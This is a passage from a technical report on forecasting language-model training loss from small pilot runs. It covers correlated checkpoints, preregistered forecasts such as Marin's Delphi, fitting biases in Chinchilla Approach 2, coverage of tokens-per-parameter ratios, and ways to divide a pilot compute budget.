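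The equation leaves out the learning rate, so the developer would take the ratio from complete small runs whose learning-rate schedule has the same shape. That ratio already includes the effect of the learning-rate decay. The developer can also use the method to estimate the final losses of larger pilot models from half-finished runs, then fit an ordinary scaling law to those estimates.

The method only works if decay removes the same proportion of the loss above E at every size, and the growing benefit of decay in Porian's experiments is a reason to check this. Poor tuning can also change the shape of a curve. Before relying on the method, the developer should test it on a medium-sized run that has finished.

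### Why 100 checkpoints are not 100 runs

Even when the learning rate is controlled for, checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, because they share a random seed, a data order and a set of hyperparameters. If a run has 100 checkpoints, a badly chosen batch size that makes the run 2% worse can raise the loss at all of them by a similar amount.

To see how little the extra checkpoints may add, split each one's error into a part that the whole run shares, with standard deviation σᵣ, and a separate fluctuation with standard deviation σ꜀. The average error of m checkpoints has variance

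σᵣ² + σ꜀²/m

Adding checkpoints shrinks only the last term. Suppose σᵣ is 0.23%, the seed noise that Kim and colleagues measured, and σ꜀ is 0.1%. With 100 checkpoints, the standard deviation of the average is still 0.23%. A fitting program that treats the checkpoints as independent would calculate 0.025%, about a ninth of the correct value.

We can also express this as an effective number of independent observations:

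m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the shared part of the variance, σᵣ²/(σᵣ² + σ꜀²). In the example ρ is 0.84, so 100 checkpoints are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Even if ρ were only 0.1, they would be worth about 9.

Checkpoints are more useful for estimating the token term. An error that raises a run's whole loss curve equally cancels when we subtract one checkpoint's loss from another's, so a single run can give a good estimate of how loss falls with more tokens. It is much less useful for estimating how loss depends on model size. With five pilot models and 100 checkpoints each, the developer has 500 losses but only five independent results for estimating E, A and α.

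Branched decays also share errors. The 36 finished losses in Hu's study came from six main runs, and the six results for each size shared an initialization and most of their training. Thirty-six separate runs would have used more compute but averaged out more of the seed noise.

The developer can estimate uncertainty more realistically by leaving out one whole run at a time, with all its checkpoints, and refitting the law. If the forecast changes a lot when one run is missing, it is less certain than the large number of checkpoints makes it seem. Leaving out random checkpoints instead would barely change the fit, because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run contain nearly the same information.

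The developer should also stop long runs from dominating the fit. If one model has 1,000 checkpoints and another has 100, ordinary least squares gives the first model ten times as much weight as the second, even though each is a single run. Choosing the same number of checkpoints from each run, spaced evenly in the logarithm of tokens, avoids this and keeps the slow final part of training from outweighing the rest.

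## How far up small runs can predict

A formula can fit every pilot run closely and still be wrong about the target model. To test it, a developer has to forecast the large model's loss, train the model and compare the actual loss with the forecast. Few developers have published such a comparison, because it requires doing a large run and being willing to disclose its loss.

### Forecasts tested on a large run

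The best-known early example is GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a curve with an irreducible loss to much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's loss on some of the company's own code, which the model had not trained on. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of that run's results, and a chart shows the final loss very close to the curve. But the company didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute and gave no figure for the error, so other developers can learn little from it about designing pilot runs.

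Later forecasts come with more detail:

| Forecast | Target's compute (FLOPs) | Compute ratio | Pilot runs | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | at least 10,000 | undisclosed | shown only on a chart |
| Gadre, 1.4B target | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 373 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Gadre, 6.9B target | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 282 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Delphi, 25B target | 10²³ | about 333 | probably dozens | within 0.2% |

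The Delphi forecast is the most convincing of these. Marin, the open research project behind Delphi, registered it in advance, so it could not adjust the formula after seeing the result. According to marin-community, the predicted loss was within 0.2% of the actual loss. An error of that size is about as large as the seed noise in the small models discussed earlier.

The error is also small compared with the improvement Marin had to predict. With the constants Besiroglu and colleagues published, the loss of a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter falls from about 2.42 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to 2.03 at 10²³. An error of 0.2% is about 0.004, or 1% of that fall. Delphi has its own data and constants, so this is only a rough guide.

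Marin also took care to keep the pilot runs comparable with the target, which *About Delphi* lists at 24.96 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens. The target and the 6.7-billion-parameter pilot both warm up the learning rate over the first 10% of training and lower it to zero over the last 20%. Other settings change according to fixed rules. The target processed about 8.4 million tokens per update, 64 times as many as the pilot. One rule lowers the learning rate as the number of tokens grows, and this alone reduces the target's rate by a factor of about 3.9. These precautions should limit the biases from poor tuning and unfinished decay, so the result is evidence for the whole recipe as well as for the fitted curve.

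Marin later registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The model has 129 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Its training compute was again 10²³ FLOPs, which corresponds to about a trillion tokens if N in the 6ND estimate is the number of active parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before the launch and that the model's loss was lower. The difference is still a forecasting error, even though a lower loss means a better model.

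### What "300×" means

Marin and Gadre's group both describe their forecasts as using about 300 times less compute than the target run. Gadre's figure includes all the pilot runs, but Marin's appears to include only the largest.

Delphi's pilot runs follow an IsoFLOP design. At each of several compute budgets, the developer trains models of different sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allows. Marin held out the runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs for testing, so the largest budget in the fit was apparently 3 × 10²⁰. A single run at that budget uses 1/333 of the compute of the 10²³-FLOP target. Finding the best model size takes at least three runs, so the target would use at most 111 times the total compute of the fitting runs.

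The true ratio is probably even lower. Open Athena's *IsoFLOP Scaling Law Experiments* lists three earlier series of Marin runs, each with 85 to 88 models at seven or eight budgets, or about 11 per budget. If Delphi also had 11 runs at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, they would take 3.3% of the target's compute, not counting the smaller runs. By comparison, Gadre's five pilots took 0.3% to 0.4% of their targets' compute.

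The design also makes the extrapolation shorter than the compute ratio suggests. The 6.7-billion-parameter pilot is fairly close to the target in size but was trained on very little text. At the same budget, a 400-million-parameter model would train on 125 billion tokens, a fifth as many as the target. An IsoFLOP fit can therefore include some models fairly close to the target in size and others fairly close in amount of text, but none close in both. This works well if the parameter and token terms add together, as the Hoffmann equation assumes.

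### Why fits that agree on small models diverge

The main difficulty in predicting the loss of much larger models from small runs is estimating the irreducible loss, E. Small models' losses are so far above E that they provide little information about its value.

To see how serious this is, we can calculate noise-free losses for the four model sizes in design B, the plan with 80 small runs, using Besiroglu's constants, in which E is 1.82. We can then fix E at 1.62 and fit the multiplier and exponent of a second curve to the same four losses.

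| Model size | Loss with E = 1.82 | Loss with E = 1.62 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27M | 4.398 | 4.393 | −0.1% |
| 48M | 3.919 | 3.923 | +0.1% |
| 86M | 3.528 | 3.532 | +0.1% |
| 153M | 3.210 | 3.207 | −0.1% |
| 8.6B | 2.148 | 2.051 | −4.5% |
| 86B | 1.963 | 1.823 | −7.1% |

The curves differ by about 0.1% at the pilot sizes and 4.5% at the 8.6-billion-parameter target. The gap keeps widening beyond that, towards 11%.

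With one run per size and seed noise of 0.23%, a developer could not tell which curve was right. Averaging 20 runs per size would cut the noise to about 0.05%, which would probably be enough. But averaging reduces only seed noise. If imperfect tuning, for example, shifted the losses by 0.1% in the wrong pattern, the developer would choose the wrong curve even with all 80 runs.

The 128-run fits by Lourie and colleagues, on models of up to 34 million parameters, diverged for this reason. They argue that comparing two sufficiently long extrapolations amounts to comparing two estimates of irreducible loss, which aren't reliable until the loss has begun to level off. Their laws did work for a shorter extrapolation, with a compute ratio of about 64.

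This helps to explain how Delphi could extrapolate across a compute ratio of 333. With Besiroglu's constants, about 57% of a 34-million-parameter model's loss is above the irreducible level, E, compared with 25% at Delphi's largest pilot budget. Larger pilots therefore provide more information about E, and repeating runs at 34 million parameters can't fully replace that information unless the formula is exactly right. Forecasting from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs thus differs in difficulty from forecasting from 10²¹ to 10²³, even though compute increases by a factor of 100 in both cases.

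A developer can check how much a forecast depends on the largest of the small runs by leaving them out and refitting. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers do this for Delphi models trained further on mathematical text. Predictions at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs get worse without these runs, and the fit eventually fails as more are removed. This is evidence for including some larger runs, although removing them also leaves fewer runs and a narrower range of sizes, which could also make the predictions worse.

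### Trying a different formula

If the Hoffmann equation has slightly the wrong form, another formula might extrapolate further from the same runs. Li and Maddison tested one in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*.

Their formula treats training as the gradual correction of errors in an endless list of independent directions. A model with N parameters can correct only the first N, so the errors in the rest remain. Each update shrinks the correctable errors, quickly in the early directions and slowly in the later ones. Small batches add noise. After K updates with batch size B, the loss is

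L = E + Σ P/n^p (over n > N) + Σ (P/n^p)(1 − γQ/n^q)^(2K) (over n ≤ N) + V/B

The first sum is the error from limited size, and the second is the error from limited training. V depends on N, K and the fitted constants, and V/B is the contribution of batch noise. There are seven constants to fit, plus an optional eighth that adjusts for normalization layers. The Hoffmann equation represents training only by the total number of tokens, so it can't distinguish many small updates from a few large ones.

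Li and Maddison fitted both formulas to runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and predicted the losses of runs up to about 1,000 times larger. They repeated the test with larger pilot runs, which reduced the gap to a factor of 64. The table gives the errors as Huber loss in units of 10⁻⁵, which can be compared with each other but not read as percentages.

| Compute gap | Formula | Error on fitted runs | Error on larger runs |
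|---|---|---|---|
| 64× | Hoffmann equation | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 64× | Noisy quadratic | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,024× | Hoffmann equation | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| 1,024× | Noisy quadratic | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The Hoffmann equation fitted the pilots more closely than the noisy quadratic but predicted the larger runs less well, so a close fit is poor evidence that a forecast will be accurate. In these experiments, the two formulas performed about equally well when the largest test run had up to 20 times the compute of the largest pilot. The Hoffmann equation became much worse from about 100 times, while the noisy quadratic held up until 4,000 times.

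Li and Maddison also refitted the noisy quadratic 100 times, each time to a random half of the pilot runs. The predictions changed little, so doubling the number of runs would probably not have improved them much. At this range, a formula with a better shape helped more than extra runs of the same kind probably would have.

This doesn't show that developers can forecast frontier models from runs that use a thousandth of the compute. The largest test run took 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is half the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, and less than Delphi's largest pilots used. The models had a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens and read 128 tokens at a time. Li and Maddison also fitted the noisy quadratic to extra pilot runs with varied batch sizes, but left these runs out of the Hoffmann fit because they made its predictions worse.

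*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) compared more formulas on data from earlier studies. In each dataset, it held out roughly the tenth of runs that used the most compute and predicted their losses from the rest. On Gadre's data, the typical error was 3.7% with the Hoffmann equation, 2.4% with a variant that allows for repeated text, and 12% with a formula that predicts loss from the number of tokens alone. On Hoffmann's data, the errors were 2.3%, 1.9% and 6.7%, respectively.

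The choice of pilot runs also mattered. When Bryant and Liu refitted the repeated-text variant to random resamples of Gadre's data, the error on the held-out runs ranged from 0.8% to 5.5%. Gadre's group had an error of 0.7% on its own two targets. The tests use different runs, but they suggest that a forecast can be much more accurate on one or two chosen targets than on average.

Bryant and Liu proposed a formula that stays below the loss of a model that has learned nothing, L₀:

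L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

Here h is the sum of three penalties, for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. For a large, well-trained model, h is small and the formula nearly matches Hoffmann's. When h is 0.02, dividing by 1 + h lowers the reducible part of the loss by only about 2%. When h is 0.5, as it might be for a tiny or barely trained model, it lowers it by a third. The two formulas differ most for such models, so a prediction based on tiny or barely trained models depends heavily on which formula the developer chooses.

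The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons, with a median advantage of 1.5 times over the best alternative. The overfitting term also matters if the target run will repeat its training text. Pilot runs that never repeat text can't show how much repetition will hurt the target's performance.

### Errors from the fitting method

Even with the right formula and no noise, a developer can introduce bias in the fitting. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined a popular method for choosing the size of the target model. It comes from Hoffmann's study, which called it Approach 2, and it works in three steps:

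1. Train models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets.
2. For each budget, fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size, and take the size at its lowest point.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these best sizes and of compute, and extend it to the target's compute.

One of their examples uses the equation from Hoffmann's study, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. To work it by hand, suppose the budget is 10²¹ FLOPs and the developer trains three models: one of the best size, one 16 times smaller and one 16 times larger. Their exact losses are:

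| Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|
| 114 million | 2.592 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.329 |
| 29.2 billion | 2.564 |

A parabola through these points reaches its minimum at 1.97 billion parameters, about 8% above the true best size. The real curve rises more slowly for larger models than for smaller ones. A parabola is symmetric, so it can match the lower loss on the larger side only by shifting its minimum towards larger models.

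Czech and colleagues found that, with 15 sizes spread over the same range, the method underestimates the best number of tokens by 5.1%. Repeating the runs would not reduce this error, because there is no noise to average out. Narrowing the range to between half and double the best size cuts the error to 0.3%. If the exponents differ by a factor of three, the widest range gives an error of 23%.

This error stays the same in percentage terms however far the prediction extends. At a larger budget, the curve keeps its shape but becomes shallower, so the estimated minimum is off by the same proportion. The straight line therefore has the right slope but is slightly too high or too low everywhere. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the method recommends 3.83 trillion tokens instead of 4.04 trillion, again 5.1% too low.

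The error does grow if developers centre their sets of model sizes in the wrong place and the mistake changes with compute. They have to guess where to centre each set, because nobody knows the best size before doing the runs. Suppose the resulting estimate of the best token count is correct at 10¹⁷ FLOPs and 10% too high at 10²¹, with the error growing steadily on a log scale. Extending the line to 10²⁴ gives an estimate that is 18% too high. Czech and colleagues saw signs of such drift in published charts for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek models.

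How much compute this wastes follows from the shape of the Hoffmann equation near its minimum. If w is the natural logarithm of the chosen token count divided by the best one, the wasted share is approximately

(α + β)/2 × w²

With the exponents above, a 5.1% error wastes less than 0.1% of the compute. In the Llama 3 data, Approach 2 recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of all five constants. That makes w 0.47, so by the rule just under 7% of the compute is wasted. Czech and colleagues calculated 6.5%, or about $1.4 million for a run the size of the largest Llama 3 model (90% interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million). After they removed budgets with badly centred or nearly flat curves, the two methods almost agreed.

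The effect on the target's loss is much smaller. With Hoffmann's constants, training on 60% too many tokens at that scale would raise the loss by less than 0.1%. The bias therefore matters mainly for deciding what to train. A developer could forecast the chosen model's loss quite accurately without noticing that a different size would have been better.

Fitting the five constants directly avoids the parabola. Czech and colleagues also made this fit more reliable. Once α and β are fixed, the equation is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three exactly, and the program searches over two numbers instead of five. On noise-free losses, this method recovered all the constants almost perfectly. With noisy small runs, the developer would still be uncertain about E, because the runs don't contain enough information to determine it precisely.

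### Do these successes favour many small runs?

It is unclear whether many small runs predict better than a few large ones. Gadre's group used five pilot runs and Delphi probably used dozens, and both forecasts were accurate at a compute ratio of around 300. Delphi's forecast was closer, but its pilots used a larger share of the target's compute. The two projects also differed in architecture, data and training recipe. Neither group repeated its forecast with the same total pilot compute split into more, smaller runs or fewer, larger ones.

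One accurate forecast is also limited evidence about a method's usual error. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a method with a standard deviation of 1% will come within 0.2% about 16% of the time, compared with 68% for a method with a standard deviation of 0.2%. Delphi's result makes it more likely that its method is usually accurate, but a less accurate method could have produced the same result by chance.

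Failed forecasts are probably underreported, since companies have little reason to publicise them. Marin has publicly registered forecasts for at least two large runs, which makes a failure harder to hide. The mixture-of-experts result is also useful here because the loss did not simply match the prediction.

Developers can test a forecast on intermediate runs before starting the full one. Delphi's held-out models at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs used 3 and 33 times the compute of the largest pilots. One run at each level would together take 11% of the target's compute, which is a lot, but the smaller run alone takes 1%. If the smaller run's result differs from its forecast by much more than seed noise, the developer can investigate before training anything larger.

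Marin has released Delphi's pilot checkpoints, so researchers could make the missing comparison without training any new models. They could choose two subsets with the same total compute, one with many small models and one with fewer, larger models, and use each to predict the same held-out runs. The results would apply to only one recipe.

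## Dividing a fixed budget among runs

A developer with a fixed compute budget must decide how large the pilot models should be, how many tokens to train each one on, and how many runs to do at each size. *Spend Less, Fit Better* tests such choices most directly. Li and colleagues took eight collections of training runs completed by other researchers, hid the runs that used the most compute, and predicted their results from those that used less, using 65 scaling laws. One collection, Farseer, involves predicting loss from parameters and tokens, the usual problem in this report. The others vary something else, such as the vocabulary or the learning rate.

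They scored the forecasts with R², which is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared deviation of the hidden losses from their own average. A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Worse forecasts score below 0, and they cut the scale off at −1.

| What varies | Cheapest half | Dearest half | Cheapest runs, equal budget | Random runs, equal budget | Chosen by algorithm |
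|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens (Farseer) | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Learning rate and batch size | −0.89 | 0.24 | −0.80 | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| Amount of repeated text | 0.54 | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Share of parameters in use | −0.67 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Number of experts | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
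| Parallel copies of the input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Mixture of training text | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

Predictions from the half of the runs that used the most compute were much more accurate than predictions from the half that used the least, but the first half used far more compute in total. In Farseer, the 22 runs that used the least compute, out of 404 available, account for only 0.028% of the total compute. A developer with enough compute to train the first half could train the second half many times over.

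The equal-budget columns give a fairer comparison because each method could use 10% of the total compute of all the available runs (50% for text mixture and share of parameters, where compute varies less between runs). Choosing the runs that used the least compute gave worse forecasts than choosing at random in five collections and better ones in two. The two methods tied on text mixture, where every run used the same compute, so both chose at random. The average gap is only 0.05, versus 0.29 between the halves, and is small compared with the variation between repetitions.

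Farseer shows a clearer difference. With 5% of the total compute, randomly selected runs scored 0.78, while the runs that used the least compute scored 0.41. A random selection includes many small models, so this supports adding some large runs to the small ones but doesn't show that a few large runs alone would do better.

### Choosing each run by its effect on the forecast

The algorithm starts with a list of affordable runs, their costs, a formula and a target. It then works as follows:

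1. Do the cheapest runs first, about 2.5 times as many as the formula has constants. For the Hoffmann equation, that means 12 or 13.
2. Fit the formula from 64 different starting guesses. The fits often settle on different constants that match the data about equally well.
3. Group the fits that make similar forecasts for the target. Keep the best fit from each group and give more weight to those that match the data more closely.
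4. Calculate the uncertainty at the target. It is the average variance of the forecast within each fit plus the variance between the fits' forecasts.
5. For each run still on the list, estimate how much its result would reduce that uncertainty.
6. Divide the expected reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4. Do the run with the highest score, then go back to step 2.

For a single target and a single fit, the reduction in step 5 is

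Cov(target, candidate)² / (σ² + Var(candidate))

The variances describe uncertainty in the fitted curve, and σ² is the noise in the new run. The covariance is large when the same uncertain constants affect both losses. A low-compute run gets a low score if the developer already knows its approximate loss, or if knowing its loss would do little to help predict the target's.

A run can also help distinguish between competing fits. The previous section compared two curves, with irreducible losses of 1.82 and 1.62, that nearly coincide for models of 27 to 153 million parameters. Extrapolated, they differ by about 0.5% at 268 million parameters and 1.9% at 1.07 billion. With seed noise of 0.23%, one run at 1.07 billion would separate the curves by about eight standard deviations. Sixteen runs at 268 million take the same compute, and their average would separate the curves about equally well.

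The larger run is the safer choice because averaging doesn't remove tuning errors. A 0.2% error is about two-fifths of the difference between the curves at 268 million parameters, but only a tenth of the difference at 1.07 billion.

The exponent of 0.4 in step 6 makes the algorithm more likely to choose runs that use a lot of compute. A run that uses 100 times as much compute as another needs to reduce uncertainty only 6.3 times as much to get the same score. With an exponent of 1, it would need to reduce uncertainty 100 times as much, and the average R² at the full budget falls from 0.79 to 0.68. Ignoring compute altogether gives an average R² of 0.76 at the full budget but −0.35 at a tenth of it, because the algorithm spends almost the entire budget on a few compute-heavy runs.

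Much of the algorithm's success comes from trying to reduce uncertainty at the target. A simpler method with the same aim, but which relies on one fit, averaged 0.77. A classical method that tries to estimate the constants as a whole precisely averaged 0.61. Precise estimates of the constants help little if the forecast depends on the one combination of them that remains uncertain.

The researchers looked up the result of each chosen run in existing data, so they could test the method without training anything. A developer would have to wait for each run to finish before choosing the next, which is slow if many processors are available. Li and colleagues also warn that the algorithm may fail when the formula is badly wrong, for example if performance changes abruptly above the pilot sizes.

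### Why adding runs can make a forecast worse

Fitting all the available runs gave an average R² of 0.71, below the 0.79 from the algorithm's selection. More data would help if the formula were exactly right. If it is slightly wrong, least squares finds the best compromise over all the runs. Most of them are usually small, so the extra runs pull the curve towards the small models and away from the target.

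Combining designs A and B from the straight-line example shows this. Design A has three fairly large runs. Adding B's 80 small runs cuts the forecast's standard deviation from 4.69σ to 0.73σ but raises its bias from 6.78c to 15.97c, where c is the curvature that the line misses. If c is more than about 0.32σ, the developer gets a better forecast from design A's three runs than from all 83.

Besides dropping small runs, a developer can change the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one in which the effects of model size and data interact. Fitted only to cheaper Farseer runs, it predicted the 112 most expensive ones with an average error of 0.60%, 3.9 times lower than the Hoffmann equation's. Both formulas used the same runs, so a developer should try several formulas before paying for more pilot runs.

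### Varying the number of tokens per parameter

The most common pilot design is to train every model on 20 tokens per parameter. This works for predicting the performance of a larger model trained at the same ratio, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from data.

To see why, write k for the ratio, so that D = kN. The Hoffmann equation becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

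If α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The runs then determine only the sum in brackets, so any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well. In practice the exponents differ slightly, by 0.06 in Hoffmann's fit and 0.018 in Besiroglu's, but this is rarely enough to separate A from B.

The table compares Besiroglu's constants with an alternative set in which A is 821 instead of 482, α is 0.354 instead of 0.348, and B is half as large.

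| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss, original constants | Loss, alternative constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 20 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| 200 million | 20 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 8.6 billion | 20 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 1 billion | 400 | 2.29 | 2.41 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the two sets agree to within about 0.01%, even for the 8.6-billion-parameter target, but at 400 they differ by 5%. Because seed noise is 0.23%, a developer could average hundreds of runs at each size at 20 tokens per parameter and still not know which set was right, whereas one run at 400 would be enough to tell.

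Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the problem affects four families of scaling law. They measure it with a condition number, the variance of the worst-determined combination of A and B divided by the variance of the best-determined one. When all runs use the same tokens-per-parameter ratio, the condition number grows as 1/(α − β)² as the exponents approach each other.

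They also trained about 1,900 models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, to compare two designs. One used 12 ratios between 1 and 5. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, which gave ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. The narrow design fitted its own training runs more closely, but the wider design predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Its typical error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the narrow design.

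The 1,500 comparisons behind the 97.3% are not independent, because they reuse the same trained models. They come from 50 combinations of dataset, formula and training stage, each fitted with 30 random seeds. The varied design still had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. But many of the held-out runs had ratios outside the narrow design's range. On held-out runs close to that range, the varied design won 72.1% of the time.

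The advantage was also smaller when Kricheli and colleagues gave the designs equal numbers of runs. With the Hoffmann equation, the varied design then won 68.5% of comparisons on average, but only about half on two specialised collections of text. In ten sets of runs released by other groups, many with larger models, varied subsets of equal size won only 50% of the time. The case against a single ratio is strong because it rests on a proof, but there is much less evidence that a developer who already uses several well-separated ratios needs a full grid.

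A developer who only needs a forecast at one ratio can avoid the problem by fitting a curve with a single shrinking term. Near the compute-optimal ratio, *Skaling* reports an average error of 0.77% for separate curves of this kind, slightly lower than the 0.88% for its own joint formula. However, the developer can't use such a curve to predict how the target would perform if it were trained for longer.

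For developers who do want to choose the ratio, Kricheli and colleagues recommend using two ratios that are far apart, with half the runs at each. Ratios k₁ and k₂ pass their test if

(k₁^(−β) − k₂^(−β))² / 4 ≥ (1 + (k₁^(−2β) + k₂^(−2β))/2)² / 100

This keeps the condition number to about 100 or less. With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 pass, since the left side is 0.0151 and the right side is 0.0123. Ratios of 20 and 100 reach only about half the required value. However, the test is approximate, and an exact calculation for the researchers' own model sizes gives a condition number within the limit for 20 and 100. Adding a ratio between the two ends usually worsens the result because it reduces the average spread.

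Training a model on 400 tokens per parameter takes 20 times the compute of training the same model on 20. A developer can get both models from one long run by branching off a short learning-rate decay after about 20 tokens per parameter, which adds about 1% to the compute.

IsoFLOP designs automatically vary the ratio of tokens to parameters, and Hoffmann's runs passed the test easily. The developer should still fit all five constants directly, because the parabola method has biases that Czech and colleagues call "structural, not statistical".

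### Starting many runs and stopping most of them

Successive halving saves compute by making decisions while the runs are in progress. The developer starts many runs, gives each a small amount of compute, and continues only the most promising ones. With 16 models and a budget of 64 units, the method has four rounds of 16 units each:

| Round | Models still training | Compute for each |
|---|---|---|
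| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |

The last two models receive 15 units each, and the eight that stop after the first round receive one.

Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) applied this to scaling laws in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*. They drew random subsets of 5, 10 or 20 from 90 training curves of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Plain halving tends to keep small models because their losses fall sooner, but those losses also level off sooner, and larger models could end up lower. They therefore also tested a version that predicts how each curve will continue, using patterns shared by all the curves, and keeps the models with the lowest predicted future loss. In most tests, when plain halving missed the best choice, this version found a model with a loss 2–3% lower on average.

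They report saving up to 98.7% of the compute. The largest saving came with a total budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs for 20 models, compared with an average of 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for training all 20 to the end. With ten times the budget, the saving was 92.9%.

Schram and colleagues checked the resulting scaling laws by measuring the area between each one and a law fitted to complete training curves, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. The areas were small, and predicting how the curves would continue made little consistent difference to them. But the measure compares two fitted lines without an irreducible loss, so the 98.7% reduction in compute doesn't mean that a developer could predict a large target equally well with 1.3% of the compute. The partially trained runs also stopped far short of what the models could achieve. In the 98.7% case, the lowest loss from plain halving was 0.67 above the best loss from full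 training.

Halving is also poorly suited to forecasting because it looks for the best model, whereas a scaling law needs accurate losses at widely spaced sizes, including small models that will never be the best. It is better suited to finding good settings at a single size, the kind of problem it was designed for. For example, a developer could train 256 configurations for a sixteenth of a run, continue the best 64 to a quarter and the best 16 to the end. That takes as much compute as 40 full runs instead of 256. A high learning rate looks worse before the decay than after it, so the developer should keep a few high-rate configurations whatever their early losses.

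### A rule for dividing the tuning effort

Small models need the most tuning, but errors at some sizes affect the forecast more than errors at others. Lourie and colleagues combine the two facts in a rule for deciding how many configurations to try at each size. As before, the best of M configurations misses the optimum by an average of A × M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. A here measures how widely the losses vary near the optimum. Multiplying this gap by the size's weight in the forecast, h, gives its contribution to the final error. The rule minimizes the sum

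Σ |hⱼ| Aⱼ Mⱼ^(−2/γⱼ)

while keeping the total compute, Σ cⱼMⱼ, within the budget. Here cⱼ is the compute for one run at size j. At the best division, an extra unit of compute reduces the error by the same amount, λ, wherever the developer spends it. Solving for the number of runs gives

Mⱼ = (2|hⱼ|Aⱼ / (γⱼλcⱼ))^(γⱼ/(γⱼ+2))

The developer then adjusts λ until the runs use exactly the available compute.

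We can apply this to the 85-unit budget from the opening example, where one unit is the compute for a 134-million-parameter run and the target model has 8.6 billion parameters. We take γ to be 2 for the smaller sizes and 1 for the larger ones, following Lourie and colleagues. We also assume that losses near the optimum have the same range at every size.

| Parameters | Units per run | Weight in forecast | γ | Configurations | Share of compute |
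|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1/16 | −1.7 | 2 | 158 | 12% |
| 67 million | 1/4 | −0.4 | 2 | 38 | 11% |
| 134 million | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 15 | 18% |
| 268 million | 4 | 2.2 | 1 | 13 | 60% |

Most of the runs are of the smallest models, though the largest models use most of the compute. According to the rule's formula, this makes the tuning error in the forecast a little over a third of what it would be if the same compute were spent on 16 configurations at each size.

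Nobody has yet shown that the rule works, and Lourie and colleagues left testing it for future work. The rule simplifies by ignoring seed noise, taking its weights from a straight line on a log-log plot, and counting only configurations fairly close to the optimum. Those configurations were about 12% of a random search at 34 million parameters and half at 134 million. Allowing for this raises the number at the smallest size from 158 to about 218 and changes the others only slightly.

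Dividing runs by the straight-line weights can also leave a size with no runs. In Lourie's example, the target is one step above the largest of four sizes, and the second-smallest size has a weight of zero. The researchers keep a single run at that size to anchor the fit. A developer who suspects that the curve has the wrong shape also needs accurate losses in the middle of the range.

### A plan for a small budget

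Suppose the target is again the 8.6-billion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, and the developer can spend 1% of its compute, or 41 units (about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs). Every pilot can use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, since it is already settled. Every final run should include the full learning-rate decay.

| Parameters | Runs to find settings | Final runs | Compute (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
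| 17 million | 256 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 34 million | 64 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 67 million | 16 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 134 million | – | 6 | 6.0 |
| 268 million | – | 1 | 4.0 |
| 537 million | – | 1 | 16.0 |
| Total | 336 | 32 | 40.6 |

The developer searches a wide range of settings at 17 million parameters, then a narrower range at the next two sizes. The developer then uses the trend in the best settings to choose settings for the larger models. The final runs use new seeds so that lucky seeds from the search don't inflate the results.

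If we fit the three-constant curve to the final runs, seed noise gives the forecast a standard deviation of 2.9σ, or about 0.7% when σ is 0.23%. Replacing the 537-million-parameter run with four more at 268 million takes the same compute and gives 3.1σ. The single larger run therefore makes the forecast slightly less noisy, and it also reduces the scale-up factor from 32 to 16.

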